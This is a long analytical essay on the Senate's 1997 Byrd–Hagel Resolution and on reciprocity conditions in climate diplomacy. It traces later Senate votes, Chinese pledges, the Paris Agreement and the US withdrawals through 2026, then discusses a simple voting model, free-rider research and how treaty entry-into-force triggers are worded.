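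The opposing argument, about past and per-person emissions, lost only some of its force. In 1997 the average person in China emitted less than a quarter as much as the average American, and by 2022 about half as much. The average Indian still emitted an eighth as much as the average American. AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) attributes nearly a quarter of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since 1850 to the United States.

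### The 2005 resolution

In the summer of 2001, a few months after Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations unanimously backed a text by Kerry and Joseph Biden urging the president to re-engage in the climate talks, the campaign group Environmental Defense reported. Like the Byrd–Hagel Resolution, the text was nonbinding.

The Senate voted again on binding limits on 22 June 2005, when McCain and Lieberman reoffered their emissions cap as an amendment to an energy bill. It lost by 60 votes to 38, compared with 55 to 43 in 2003. Ebell (2005), a Competitive Enterprise Institute official who opposed the cap, explained in an email, *McLieberman vote tallies, 6-05*, that four Democrats voted no because the sponsors had added incentives for nuclear power. With those four, the cap would have had 42 votes, so support had hardly changed since 2003.

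About an hour and a half later, senators voted on a sense-of-the-Senate resolution by Jeff Bingaman, who had questioned Byrd about the wording in 1997. Bingaman offered it as a substitute for a modest emissions law that he and Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican, had spent weeks trying to write. They could not find enough senators who thought it workable. The resolution called on Congress to enact "mandatory, market-based limits and incentives" to slow, stop and reverse the growth of emissions. These should not "significantly harm" the American economy and should "encourage comparable action" by major trading partners and large emitters, according to the U.S. Senate text.

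These two provisions cover the same subjects as clauses (A) and (B) of the Byrd–Hagel Resolution, but Bingaman changed the order in which countries would act. In 1997 the Senate wanted developing countries to accept commitments in the same agreement as the United States. In 2005 the United States would act first, and its example or its trade policy was supposed to get other countries to follow. China could not block an American law under these terms by refusing to act, because the law only had to encourage China to do so. The provision also left out the world's poorest countries, which Bingaman had worried about in 1997.

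Bingaman's economic test was, if anything, stricter than Byrd–Hagel's, because "significant" harm is easier to show than "serious" harm. But he had an official estimate, which the Senate had lacked in 1997. In *Senator Bingaman's Floor Statement on Climate Resolution* (2005), he cites government modelling of a plan by the National Commission on Energy Policy, which was the basis for his work with Domenici. Total economic output over 2005–2025 would be $312.16 trillion with the plan and $312.47 trillion without it, a difference of 0.1 percent. The cost was low partly because the plan would let emissions keep rising, though more slowly, for ten years and start to fall only after about 2020.

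Bingaman said he had voted for the Byrd–Hagel Resolution, but "that does not mean we should not take this step." He was right, since the Senate's advice in 1997 concerned international agreements and did not oppose domestic limits. He had also weakened his own text to win votes. A draft from the evening before, published by the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee (2005), called on Congress to act before the end of that year's session. The version put to a vote dropped the deadline and added the words "and incentives".

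Opponents moved to table the resolution, which would have killed it, and lost by 53 votes to 44. Fifteen of the 53 had voted against the cap that afternoon, including the four Democrats who disliked the nuclear incentives. Inhofe accused such senators of playing both sides, and AIP quotes him as saying that a sense of the Senate does nothing "except offer cover". Ebell called such resolutions "essentially hot air". Both descriptions apply equally to the Byrd–Hagel Resolution, although opponents of Kyoto had been citing it for eight years. Ebell's stronger point was that the economic proviso allowed a senator to support the resolution and still reject any particular bill as too harmful.

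Byrd and Hagel both voted against the cap, the only bill on the floor that would have imposed mandatory American limits. Byrd then voted to keep Bingaman's resolution, while Hagel voted to kill it. Byrd's position had therefore shifted somewhat since 1997, because he now supported mandatory limits in principle without first requiring a commitment from China. Max Baucus, who in 1997 had insisted that any treaty include emissions trading, voted against a cap with trading and then voted with Hagel to kill the resolution.

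The Senate approved Hagel's own climate amendment by 66 votes to 29. It encouraged technologies that lower emissions per unit of GDP, and their export to developing countries, but did not require anyone to reduce emissions. The Congressional Research Service (2005) found similar provisions in the final energy act. Bingaman's resolution, which had become section 1612 of the Senate's bill, was dropped in negotiations with the House.

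### Pledges from China, 2009 to 2014

Late in his presidency, Bush offered the kind of terms he had left out of his 2001 letter. Biniaz (2019) writes in *The Paris Agreement* that the Bush administration sought an agreement in which every country would choose its own climate actions, none of them legally binding, and in which China and other major developing countries would make commitments. Biniaz was the State Department's lead climate lawyer from 1989 to early 2017, under presidents of both parties. She thinks Bush failed partly because he ran out of time and partly because he lacked the credibility to draw other governments away from the Kyoto model.

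President Barack Obama kept most of this approach. His negotiators refused to consider binding commitments for developed countries unless at least the major developing emitters accepted them too. Under the accord reached at Copenhagen in December 2009, more than 80 countries, including all the major economies, submitted targets they had chosen themselves. China promised to lower its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 40 to 45 percent between 2005 and 2020, a much larger version of Argentina's 1998 offer.

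The American target again depended on the Senate. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to cap emissions, and American negotiators expected the Senate to settle on a similar number. They therefore offered a cut "in the range of 17%", in line with "anticipated" legislation, as Biniaz recalls in an interview, the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CleanLaw EP112 Transcript* (2026). Senate leaders gave up on the legislation in July 2010, a few weeks after Byrd died.

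This was the closest the Senate had come to considering binding American limits after China had made a pledge, and the bill's supporters could not find the 60 votes they needed. Their failure is evidence against the idea that China's inaction had been the main obstacle, but it is not conclusive, because unemployment was near 10 percent and any measure that raised energy prices would have had trouble passing. Some senators may also have thought China's pledge too weak, since it was voluntary and allowed Chinese emissions to keep growing. Growth alone would not have breached the 1997 terms as Byrd had explained them, but the pledge did not satisfy clause (A) because it was not binding.

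In November 2014 Obama and President Xi Jinping announced new targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26 to 28 percent below 2005 levels by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to stop rising around 2030. China's target was dated and more specific than anything it had offered before Kyoto. It still fell short of clause (A) because China did not state how high its emissions would be at the peak, was not legally bound to the date, and set a deadline five years after the American one.

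McConnell, soon to be Senate majority leader, complained that the deal required China to do nothing for 16 years. In 1997 he had complained that developing countries would have no obligations, and now that China had accepted a limit, he objected that it would apply too late. He was exaggerating, because a country cannot stop its emissions from growing in 2030 if it keeps building coal-fired power stations until then. Byrd had used the same point to argue for early action by China.

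### Whether Paris meets the 1997 terms

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 requires every party, rich or poor, to submit a target for its emissions, update it and report on its progress. It does not require any party to meet its target. New Zealand had suggested this mixture of binding procedures and non-binding targets. American negotiators contributed the idea that each country should set its own target without seeking other countries' approval.

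The Senate's demand helped shape this design. Biniaz told the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program that every administration since 1997 had been mindful of the resolution, and that Obama's did not want to "bring home another Kyoto Protocol". In *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, Milkoreit also uses Putnam's two-level game to argue that American domestic politics constrained the agreement's terms and contributed to a system of voluntary pledges that other governments had forcefully rejected in 2009.

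Biniaz argues that the Paris Agreement passes the Senate's test, although the resolution "technically does not apply" because Paris does not make any country's target binding. She thinks that Paris still "clearly reflects the Resolution in spirit", because it covers developed and developing countries alike. On clause (B), she argues that serious harm to the American economy is unlikely, since the United States chooses its own target, may change it later, and would not breach the agreement by missing it.

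Critics can correctly reply that the condition, as written, was never met, because neither China nor India has accepted the kind of mandatory commitment that clause (A) describes. Bodansky (2016) narrows this objection somewhat by pointing out that the Paris Agreement is a treaty, that it creates legal obligations, and that complying with them is not voluntary. China is therefore legally bound to submit a target and report on it, but these duties do not cap its emissions.

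The critics' reading is a weaker reason for the United States to leave. Clause (A) ruled out an agreement that bound Americans and exempted the Chinese, and Paris is not such an agreement, because it leaves both countries free to miss their targets. The lack of binding targets was also not only a concession to developing countries. Biniaz says the United States did not want to negotiate its target with other governments either, and she doubts that the United States or China would have joined an agreement with binding, negotiated targets. Negotiators achieved equal treatment by lowering the American obligation rather than raising China's to the level of a Kyoto target.

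Hagel told a House hearing in April 2019 that he had supported the Paris Agreement "because it met the requirements of the Byrd-Hagel resolution", since all nations would take "measurable, reportable, and verifiable steps" to reduce their emissions. That is a looser requirement than the one in his resolution, which called for commitments mandated by an agreement. By then he had left the Senate and served as Obama's secretary of defense, so he no longer answered to Nebraska voters and had ties to the administration that negotiated Paris. His testimony suggests that he didn't oppose every climate agreement, but it doesn't show that he would have accepted binding limits on the United States in return for binding limits on China. The Paris Agreement required neither, and he had voted against American caps in 2003 and 2005.

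Kerry's record is easier to interpret. He voted for the resolution in 1997 and for the McCain–Lieberman emissions cap in 2003 and 2005, and as secretary of state he led the American delegation at the Paris climate talks.

### The senators who stayed

At least six senators who had spoken in the 1997 debate were still in office when governments adopted the Paris Agreement: the Democrats Mikulski, Murray and Wyden, and the Republicans Inhofe, McConnell and Roberts. The three Democrats had voted for a mandatory American cap in 2005, when China had no emissions target. The three Republicans had voted against the cap and then voted to kill Bingaman's resolution.

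In 2017 those three Republicans were among 22 senators who wrote to President Donald Trump in favour of leaving the Paris Agreement. China's commitments do not seem to have decided the position of any of the six, since the Democrats were willing to act before China promised anything and the Republicans remained opposed after it had. The six chose to speak in one debate, so they are not a fair sample of the 95 senators who voted for the resolution, but they include some of its most vocal supporters.

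Paris never came to a vote in the Senate either, so nobody can say how many votes it would have received. Obama joined it as an executive agreement, which a president can conclude without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Biniaz says this was "not a close case" legally, because the targets were not binding and the Senate had already approved the 1992 convention. Eleven senators had asked Obama before the conference whether he would treat the agreement as a treaty, but took no position on it. A few senators proposed resolutions calling on him to submit it to the Senate, but none came close to winning a majority.

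In their letter, the 22 senators warned that campaigners would use the agreement in American courts to stop the administration from repealing Obama's rules on power plants. If they were right, a target that was voluntary for every country might still have constrained the United States more than China, whose citizens have less chance of suing their government successfully. This is a kind of reciprocity argument, though different from the one made in 1997. Biniaz considers the fear groundless. She writes that courts cannot normally apply the agreement and that it does not require a country to achieve its target or adopt any particular law.

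In her 2018 paper, Biniaz calls it curious that neither the Trump administration nor the Senate seemed to use the Byrd–Hagel Resolution when considering whether to stay in the Paris Agreement. A likely explanation is that it no longer helped either side much. Opponents who cited it would have drawn attention to a test that the agreement arguably passed, and that one of the resolution's sponsors thought it had passed. Supporters who cited it would have had to explain that clause (A) did not apply because the agreement's targets were not binding, which was the feature critics disliked most.

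### The reasons for leaving

Trump announced the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 1 June 2017. According to Biniaz, he said that the agreement "punishes" the United States and would impose "draconian" economic burdens. He also complained that China could go on increasing its emissions for 13 years. The complaint about economic burdens resembles clause (B). The complaint about China resembles clause (A), except that China now had a target and Trump thought it too easy. Kyl had predicted such targets in 1997, so opponents who called China's target too easy in 2017 had not necessarily changed their position.

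Other critics objected that nobody could enforce the pledges. *The Paris agreement got the logic of climate action all wrong*, a 2017 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, traces the mistake to a 2014 conference in Lima, where diplomats gave up on binding targets. Under the new system, a country could promise "great achievements or nothing at all" and change its promise at will. This objection is hard to reconcile with Trump's, because if China could ignore its target without consequences, so could the United States, and the agreement could not have imposed draconian burdens on either.

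Trump could also have changed the American target without leaving. He suggested that he might stay on fairer terms, but Biniaz found no evidence that his administration ever described them. Bush had not described acceptable terms in his 2001 letter either. Biniaz notes that Trump could have asked other large economies for stronger targets and used the year's notice before withdrawal as a deadline.

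The first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 4 November 2020, and President Biden returned the United States to the agreement on 19 February 2021. 21st Century Chronicle published these dates, which a United Nations spokesman gave to reporters. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Reciprocity played a smaller part in the administration's reasons this time. Trump still called the agreement "very unfair" to America. But Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026) reports that when the exit took effect on 27 January 2026, a White House spokeswoman said the agreement had "undermined American values and priorities", wasted taxpayers' money and slowed economic growth. A stronger Chinese target would not have addressed any of those complaints. The article attributes to unnamed critics of the agreement the argument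 that other large polluters avoid comparable commitments.

The administration had gone further on 7 January, announcing that the United States would leave the 1992 convention and dozens of other international bodies. The convention does not require the United States to cut its emissions, and the Senate had approved it without opposition. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called these bodies wasteful, badly run or a threat to American sovereignty. He said the United States would not support bodies that were "irrelevant to or in conflict with our interests" (Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg, 2026, *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty*). Kerry called the decision "a gift to China".

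Biniaz suspects a more practical motive. Only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, and she has heard that some officials disliked how quickly Biden had brought the country back. She also thinks the administration had become more united. During Trump's first term, some officials wanted to stay in Paris with a weaker target while others wanted to leave both agreements, and they compromised by leaving only Paris.

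Two other decisions are hard to explain as demands for equal treatment. In 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency withheld American emissions data from the United Nations for the first time, although in 2018 the first Trump administration had praised new reporting rules under the Paris Agreement for "holding our economic competitors accountable" to standards that the United States had met since the early 1990s. The second Trump administration also threatened tariffs against countries that supported a proposed charge on ships' emissions, which would have applied to Chinese and American vessels alike. Governments postponed the measure.

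The objection shifted as critics of the resolution would have expected. In 1997 it was that developing countries had no commitments, and between 2014 and 2017 it was that their commitments were late, weak or unenforceable. By 2026 the administration was objecting to international climate policy itself. These objections came from presidents and Senate leaders, and mostly different people held those positions in 1997. The shift is evidence that meeting the condition would not have been enough for the later leaders, but not that Byrd or the other senators who wanted a treaty were insincere.

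### The American position in December 2026

The United States is still a party to the 1992 convention, but not to the Paris Agreement. On 27 February 2026 it gave notice that it would leave the convention, and the exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026). The only other countries outside the Paris Agreement are Iran, Libya and Yemen, according to The Independent's *Trump officially pulls US out of landmark Paris climate agreement*.

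The US government sent no delegation to the climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, the second in a row it had missed. Democratic members of Congress and governors went anyway, shortly after their party's victories in the congressional elections. They promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility", according to *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026).

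Under international law, a later president could rejoin the convention within 90 days and Paris 30 days after that. American law is less settled. The Senate could approve the convention again with a two-thirds vote, or both houses could pass an ordinary law. Biniaz argues that a president could also rely on the consent the Senate gave in 1992, because leaving a treaty does not cancel the Senate's permission to join it. If she is right, the United States could return to both agreements without another Senate vote.

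## When a reciprocity condition blocks agreement

China and India never accepted the binding limits that clause (A) of the Byrd–Hagel Resolution required. The senators who voted for the resolution had very different aims, but a reciprocity condition can block an agreement whatever its backers want. Opponents may choose it because they expect the other countries to refuse. Sincere supporters may ask for something the others cannot accept. Or both sides may want an agreement while each waits for the other to act first.

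### Conditions that opponents expect to fail

An opponent of a climate treaty who rejects it outright has to argue that the problem is exaggerated or that the cost is too high, and he may lose voters who disagree. If he says instead that he will accept a limit when China does, he sounds reasonable and risks little, as long as he has good reason to expect China to refuse.

*Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) catalogues 12 arguments that accept climate change but justify doing little about it. One, called "whataboutism", points to the larger emissions of other countries. Another, the "free rider" excuse, holds that other countries will take advantage of whoever acts first. The paper's example of whataboutism comes from Nigel Farage, a British politician who objected to closing aluminium smelters and steelworks in a country that produced 1.8 percent of the world's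 carbon dioxide. One such country can do little alone, but if the world consisted of 50 countries that each emitted 2 percent, all of them could make Farage's argument, and nobody would act.

Lamb and colleagues write that these arguments too often set "unrealistic conditions for taking action". They also say that the arguments may contain partial truths and be offered in good faith, and that the catalogue does not attribute motives to anyone. Their method could not have established motives, because they started with their own list of arguments and refined it using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and media from four countries. These sources show that people make the arguments, but not how many of those people would support a limit if the other countries accepted one.

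Poorer countries can use fairness in the same way. According to a comment article in Climate Home News, governments with other reasons to dislike an agreement sometimes use equity "as an excuse". An oil exporter, for example, loses income when its customers burn less oil, however fairly countries share the cuts. It may prefer to talk about rich countries' historical responsibility, which is easier to defend than protecting its oil sales.

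### Sincere demands that other countries cannot accept

A supporter of a treaty may misjudge what the other side can concede, as Byrd may have done if he took China's refusal for a bargaining position. Supporters can also make demands that are each reasonable but together unachievable. Suppose a senator wants the large developing countries to join, to accept binding schedules, to start at the same time as the United States, and to take part in emissions trading. If each demand has a 60 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of winning all four is only 13 percent. A country that accepts one demand may be readier to accept the next, so the true figure could be higher. But adding a demand can never raise the chance of winning them all, and a coalition as mixed as the one of 1997 has many members with demands to add.

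Stern (2020), in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, replied to Lamb and colleagues that advocates of climate action can also delay it, for instance by insisting on transformational change and rejecting incremental steps. Someone who insists on an absolute cut in China's emissions and rejects a slower rise may get neither.

Even when both sides are willing to trade, they have to agree on what counts as a fair exchange. In a 1986 article in *International Organization*, the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished two kinds of reciprocity. In *specific reciprocity*, specified partners exchange items of equivalent value, as when two neighbours trade evenings of babysitting. In *diffuse reciprocity*, people define equivalence less strictly, the partner may be a group, and norms of obligation matter more. For example, a villager who helps with someone's harvest may expect help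 later from whoever is free.

The Senate asked for something close to specific reciprocity, with a dated commitment from each side in the same agreement. This protects a country from making concessions without getting any in return, but it works only if the partners can compare what they give. The United States and China measured fairness differently. Equal percentage cuts, for example, would not have evened out their emissions per person.

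The 1992 convention relied more on diffuse reciprocity. Rich countries would lead, and the others would presumably do more as they grew richer. This spared governments an argument about whether their commitments were equivalent, but it set no date for developing countries to start doing more. Keohane thought neither specific nor diffuse reciprocity was a perfect formula for cooperation, and that some institutions, particularly in international trade, had combined some of the benefits of both.

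Demanding that commitments be equivalent in value is also separate from demanding that they come close together in time. *Who owes whom, how much, and when?* (2002), an article on exchange between states, points out that scholars had recognised only partners who insist on both and partners who are relaxed about both. But a government can insist on one and be flexible about the other. Byrd was strict about timing but flexible about value, since he would have accepted modest first targets for China. New Zealand's plan at Kyoto was more flexible about timing.

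### A model of the vote

A small model with invented numbers illustrates why people with opposite aims may back the same condition.

Let *p* be the chance that the other countries meet the condition. An opponent loses *L* if the limit binds his country. If he refuses openly, he pays *r* in lost votes or reputation. Backing the condition exposes him to an expected loss of *pL*, so he backs it when

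*pL* < *r*.

A conditional supporter gains *G* if his country and the others all accept limits, and loses *D* if his country accepts one and the others do not. With the condition in place, his country acts only if the others do, so he can expect *pG*. The alternative is for his country to commit itself without any condition. Let *q* be the chance that the others would then join anyway. He prefers the condition when

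*pG* > *qG* − (1 − *q*)*D*.

If *L* = 10, *r* = 1, *G* = 10, *D* = 5 and *q* = 0.3, committing without a condition is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 to the supporter.

| | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's expected loss if he backs the condition | 0.5 | 5 |
| Opponent's cost of refusing openly | 1 | 1 |
| **Opponent's vote** | Yes | No |
| Supporter's expected gain with the condition | 0.5 | 5 |
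| Supporter's expected gain without it | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Supporter's vote** | Yes | Yes |

When the other countries have a 5 percent chance of meeting the condition, both men vote yes, so an observer cannot tell from the votes which one is the opponent. When the chance is 50 percent, only the supporter votes yes. The opponent changes his vote at *p* = *r*/*L*, which is 10 percent here. An observer can therefore infer motives from the votes only when the other countries have a realistic chance of meeting the condition.

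In July 1997 the Berlin Mandate and China's refusals made *p* low. When *p* is low, the model predicts a lopsided vote, like the actual 95–0, whether the Senate contains both types or only conditional supporters. The result therefore cannot show that the Senate was divided between the two types.

The supporter in this example also helps to block the agreement he wants, since the condition lowers the chance of a joint agreement from 30 percent to 5 percent. He accepts the lower chance because the condition protects him from a 70 percent chance of acting alone, a sensible choice given his beliefs and what he stands to lose.

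But his choice depends heavily on *q*. If he puts the chance that others will follow at 40 percent instead of 30, committing without a condition is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5, or 1. That is more than the 0.5 he expects from a condition with a 5 percent chance, so he votes against the condition, and only the opponent still backs it. Two senators who want the same treaty can therefore vote differently because one thinks China would follow an American lead and the other doubts it. Bingaman's 2005 resolution, which called for the United States to act first and encourage others, makes more sense when *q* is high.

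### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is that politicians can change their minds. It assumes that an opponent who backs the condition must accept the limit once the others meet it. The Byrd–Hagel Resolution imposed no such duty, and Inhofe cosponsored it while saying that he would oppose ratification anyway. Suppose an opponent who breaks his word suffers embarrassment of 1.5. If the condition has an even chance of being met (*p* = 0.5), backing it carries an average penalty of 0.75, less than the penalty of 1 for refusing openly. He therefore votes yes, and the vote no longer distinguishes him from a supporter. A vote reveals motives only if its backers also face a real penalty for refusing later, which careful drafting can sometimes provide.

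The model also treats each vote as if it decided the outcome. But the resolution had enough sponsors to pass without other votes, so senators who had not sponsored it had little reason to weigh *p*. They could vote yes to avoid criticism, whatever they thought of the treaty. Their votes are therefore especially weak evidence of what they wanted.

The model assumes that everyone agrees on *p*, but senators may have disagreed. One who thought China would never give in could vote the same way as another who thought pressure would work. Open refusal would also have hurt some senators more politically than others. It may have done almost no harm to a senator whose voters disliked any climate treaty, in which case he would have gained little by presenting his refusal as a condition.

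*p* is not fixed either, because making a demand can change how the other side responds to it. Clinton's call for participation, for example, made the Group of 77 wary. Some people also vote for reasons outside the model, such as Byrd's wish to defend the Senate's role in making treaties.

### Waiting for the other side

Agreement can fail even if there are no opponents. Suppose two governments both have the supporter's preferences. Each gains 10 if both cut their emissions, loses 5 if it cuts alone, and gets nothing if neither cuts. A government should be willing to start without a guarantee if it thinks the chance that the other will also act is more than one in three, because at one in three the expected gain equals the expected loss. If each puts the chance at 30 percent, both wait. Each then sees the other doing nothing and concludes that it was right to be cautious. If each had put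 the chance at 40 percent, both would have acted and gained 10.

Nyborg (2014), in *Reciprocal climate negotiators*, modelled this problem with many countries, each more willing to cut emissions if others do. In her model, an outcome in which no country takes part is always stable, because no country has a reason to act first. A coalition of all or most countries can also be stable if enough countries care strongly enough about reciprocity. So "we will act if they act" can lead to full agreement or to none, and which one results may depend on what governments expect of one another.

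The order of action also matters. Two governments that each say "we will act if you act" can satisfy both conditions by starting on the same day, but if each says "we will act after you have acted", no sequence can satisfy both. Brazil's reply to New Zealand's plan was a demand of the second kind. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* explains that governments make such demands because the side that acts first in an exchange risks exploitation and has to trust the other.

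Industries within a single country can reach the same deadlock. Lamb and colleagues quote a board member of a car manufacturer who said that a carbon price would not work if it singled out land transport, and that the government should first include agriculture. They also quote the Irish Farmers' Association, which said that the first thing everyone could do for the climate was to use lower-carbon cars. Either speaker may have opposed climate action, but even if both were sincere, a government that waited to satisfy both would have done nothing.

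A conditional promise is meant to end the waiting by rewarding the other side for acting. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) tested how such promises affect public opinion, using three experiments in ten major emitting countries. Only unconditional pledges increased support in other countries for more ambitious policy. A government that promises to cut more if its neighbours do may therefore fail to create the public pressure that would help them accept. However, the experiments measured only public opinion, and a foreign negotiator may well accept an offer that voters ignore.

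### Whether fear of free riders drives climate policy

A free rider benefits from other countries' emissions cuts without making its own. If governments hold back mainly because they fear free riders, a reciprocity condition addresses the real obstacle, and they should become more willing to act once others commit. If the main obstacle is instead that domestic industries and voters object to the cost, a commitment from China will change much less.

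In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue that domestic conflict explains climate policy better than free riding does. They reviewed statistical data, archives and interviews with political elites, and found the evidence for free riding weak compared with the theory's influence. They reasoned that if the theory were right, governments would match one another's policies and do little until a treaty restrained free riders. They found support for neither prediction. In their view, climate policy depends on which groups within each country win and lose, and on which of them has more power.

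Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of collective action make neither prediction, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the models are right. Suppose, for example, that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage to the world, of which $20 falls on one country. A government that cares only about its own residents will make every cut that costs less than $20 a tonne and none that costs more. It is free riding, because it ignores $80 of damage to everyone else, but it still makes some cuts without a treaty. If other countries begin to cut, a tonne of its own emissions still does it $20 of damage, so it has no reason to change its policy.

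The objection is logically sound, because a government that acts alone and does not imitate its neighbours may still be a free rider. But this removes a piece of evidence against the theory without supplying any for it. Aklin and Mildenberger gave the same answer, judging by the title of their rejoinder, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023).

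A better test would use a prediction that the theory actually makes. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, derived one from country size. A country with a larger share of the world's population suffers more of the damage from its own emissions. If the country in the example were twice as large, $40 of the $100 might fall on it, and it should be willing to pay for cuts costing up to $40 a tonne. Large countries should therefore set higher carbon prices than small ones, other things being equal. Schmidt and colleagues found no support for this in actual carbon prices. Their result favours Aklin and Mildenberger, although carbon prices are an incomplete measure of policy. The United States, for instance, has relied more on tax credits and regulation.

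Public opinion also offers little support for the free-rider theory. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, found that citizens of the United States and 25 other countries had little enthusiasm for cutting fossil fuel use only if other countries did the same. Respondents were more willing to punish countries that polluted, for example with economic sanctions. Reciprocity may still have mattered to the senators of 1997, who heard more from the AFL-CIO and industry than from the average citizen.

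*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges to Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* proposes a "Climate Reciprocity Ratio", which divides the emission cuts pledged by the rest of the world by those pledged by the United States. If the United States pledged to cut 1 billion tonnes and all other countries together pledged to cut 5 billion, the ratio would be 5. A high ratio would show that Americans were not carrying the burden alone, but other countries might have made all their pledges for domestic reasons rather than because of the American one.

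Both explanations may be partly right. The political scientist Justin Melnick argues that one country's climate policy has two opposite effects on others. They are tempted to free ride, but they also learn more about whether a greener economy can succeed, and may follow if the news is good. If he is right, a country that acts first would raise *q*, the chance that others join without a condition, and a condition that keeps every country waiting would prevent this learning.

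Domestic conflict and fear of foreign competition are also hard to separate in some industries. A binding Chinese target might have changed the vote of a senator worried mainly about steel, but it would have been much less likely to sway one worried mainly about coal, because the threat to coal was a domestic switch to natural gas.

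## How the wording of a condition decides whether it can be met

How likely other countries are to meet a reciprocity condition depends mainly on what they want, but also on how the condition is written. The drafters choose the *trigger*, the event that must happen before the promised action is due. They decide who must act, what act counts, by what deadline, and who judges whether it has happened. They also decide what their own country does while it waits.

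Three of the four cases below are rules for a treaty's entry into force, and the fourth is an offer the European Union made to other governments. An entry-into-force rule is a reciprocity condition that all the parties share, because a country that ratifies early is not bound by the treaty until enough others have ratified too.

| Case | Trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, 1987 | Ratification by 11 countries that account for two-thirds of world consumption | Met in time for the planned start on 1 January 1989 |
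| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Ratification by all 44 states on a list | Nine states still missing in September 2026 |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Ratification by 55 countries, including Annex I Parties with 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | Met in November 2004; in force from February 2005 |
| EU offer to cut emissions by 30 percent instead of 20 by 2020, made in 2007 | Comparable cuts by other developed countries and adequate contributions from the more advanced developing ones | Never triggered |

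### Whose action is required

A condition is easiest to block when it requires action from every state on a list. The test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until every state on its list ratifies it. Governments negotiated the treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, and the list contains the conference members that had nuclear power or research reactors, as Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains. According to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation*, 179 states have ratified the treaty. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought it no closer to entry into force, because Tonga is not on the list. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) names the nine listed states whose ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India,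 Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

Suppose each of the 44 states had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others. The chance of all 44 ratifying would be only about 10 percent. If the treaty needed any 40 of them, the chance would be about 93 percent. Real decisions are not independent, since India considers what China does and Pakistan considers what India does, and requiring only 40 would not have brought this treaty into force either. But the example shows how much it can matter to let a few states stay out.

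The negotiators made the list because a test ban would achieve little without the states able to test. But the 44-state rule adds less protection than it seems to, because the treaty also has a withdrawal clause. As Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2026) describes, a party may leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardise its "supreme interests". If the ban had begun without India and India had then tested a weapon, China could have left.

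Kyoto's rule required ratification by countries that produced 55 percent of Annex I emissions but named no country, so Bush's rejection did not end the treaty. The United States had produced about 36 percent of those emissions, which left 64 percent from which to reach the threshold. Any remaining country with more than about 9 percent could therefore block the treaty, and Russia had 17 percent. UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* calls Russia's ratification "vital" after the American decision. CMS's *Kyoto Protocol to come into force following ratification by Russia* dates the ratification to 18 November 2004, 90 days before the treaty became binding on 128 parties.

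The United States nearly made the Montreal Protocol easier to block. Under the draft of early September 1987, countries could have prevented entry into force only if they together produced 40 percent of the world's chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals at issue. The United States then proposed to let any country that produced 10 percent do so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty*, which would have given Japan and the Soviet Union a veto each. New Zealand's chief delegate compared the proposal to "basing votes at the International Whaling Commission on the size of your catch". American officials wanted to protect their industry from competitors outside the treaty, and one called the veto more symbolic than real because he expected every major producer to join.

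The final rule fell between the two proposals. The United States and the European Community each accounted for about 30 percent of consumption, so Sofaer and Negroponte (1987), in *Transmittal to the Senate of the Montreal Protocol*, called ratification by both "in effect a prerequisite". If either had stayed out, countries with another 4 percent could have blocked the treaty by staying out too. Neither Japan nor the Soviet Union could have blocked it alone.

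### What act counts

Ratification is a good trigger because it either has happened or has not. The European offer of 2007 was looser. European leaders promised to cut emissions 20 percent below 1990 levels whatever others did, and to raise the cut to 30 percent if other developed countries made comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. The offer did not specify how to compare one country's cut with another's. The 17 percent cut that the United States offered in 2009 looked close to the European 20 percent, but it was measured from 2005 and was only about 4 percent below American emissions in 1990. A European government that opposed the 30 percent target could call the American cut insufficient, and supporters of the target had no agreed measure to cite in reply.

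Vague wording can also help supporters of a commitment, because it lets them accept an imperfect response. Whether it blocks the commitment depends on who interprets it and what that person wants.

A precise condition can still demand too much or too little. One of the Kyoto Protocol's two conditions for entry into force was 55 ratifications. Developing countries that accepted no emissions limits counted toward that number, so reaching it did not show that 55 countries would cut emissions. Clause (A) of the Byrd–Hagel Resolution ruled out voluntary targets, but an emissions limit too high to constrain any country would have satisfied it.

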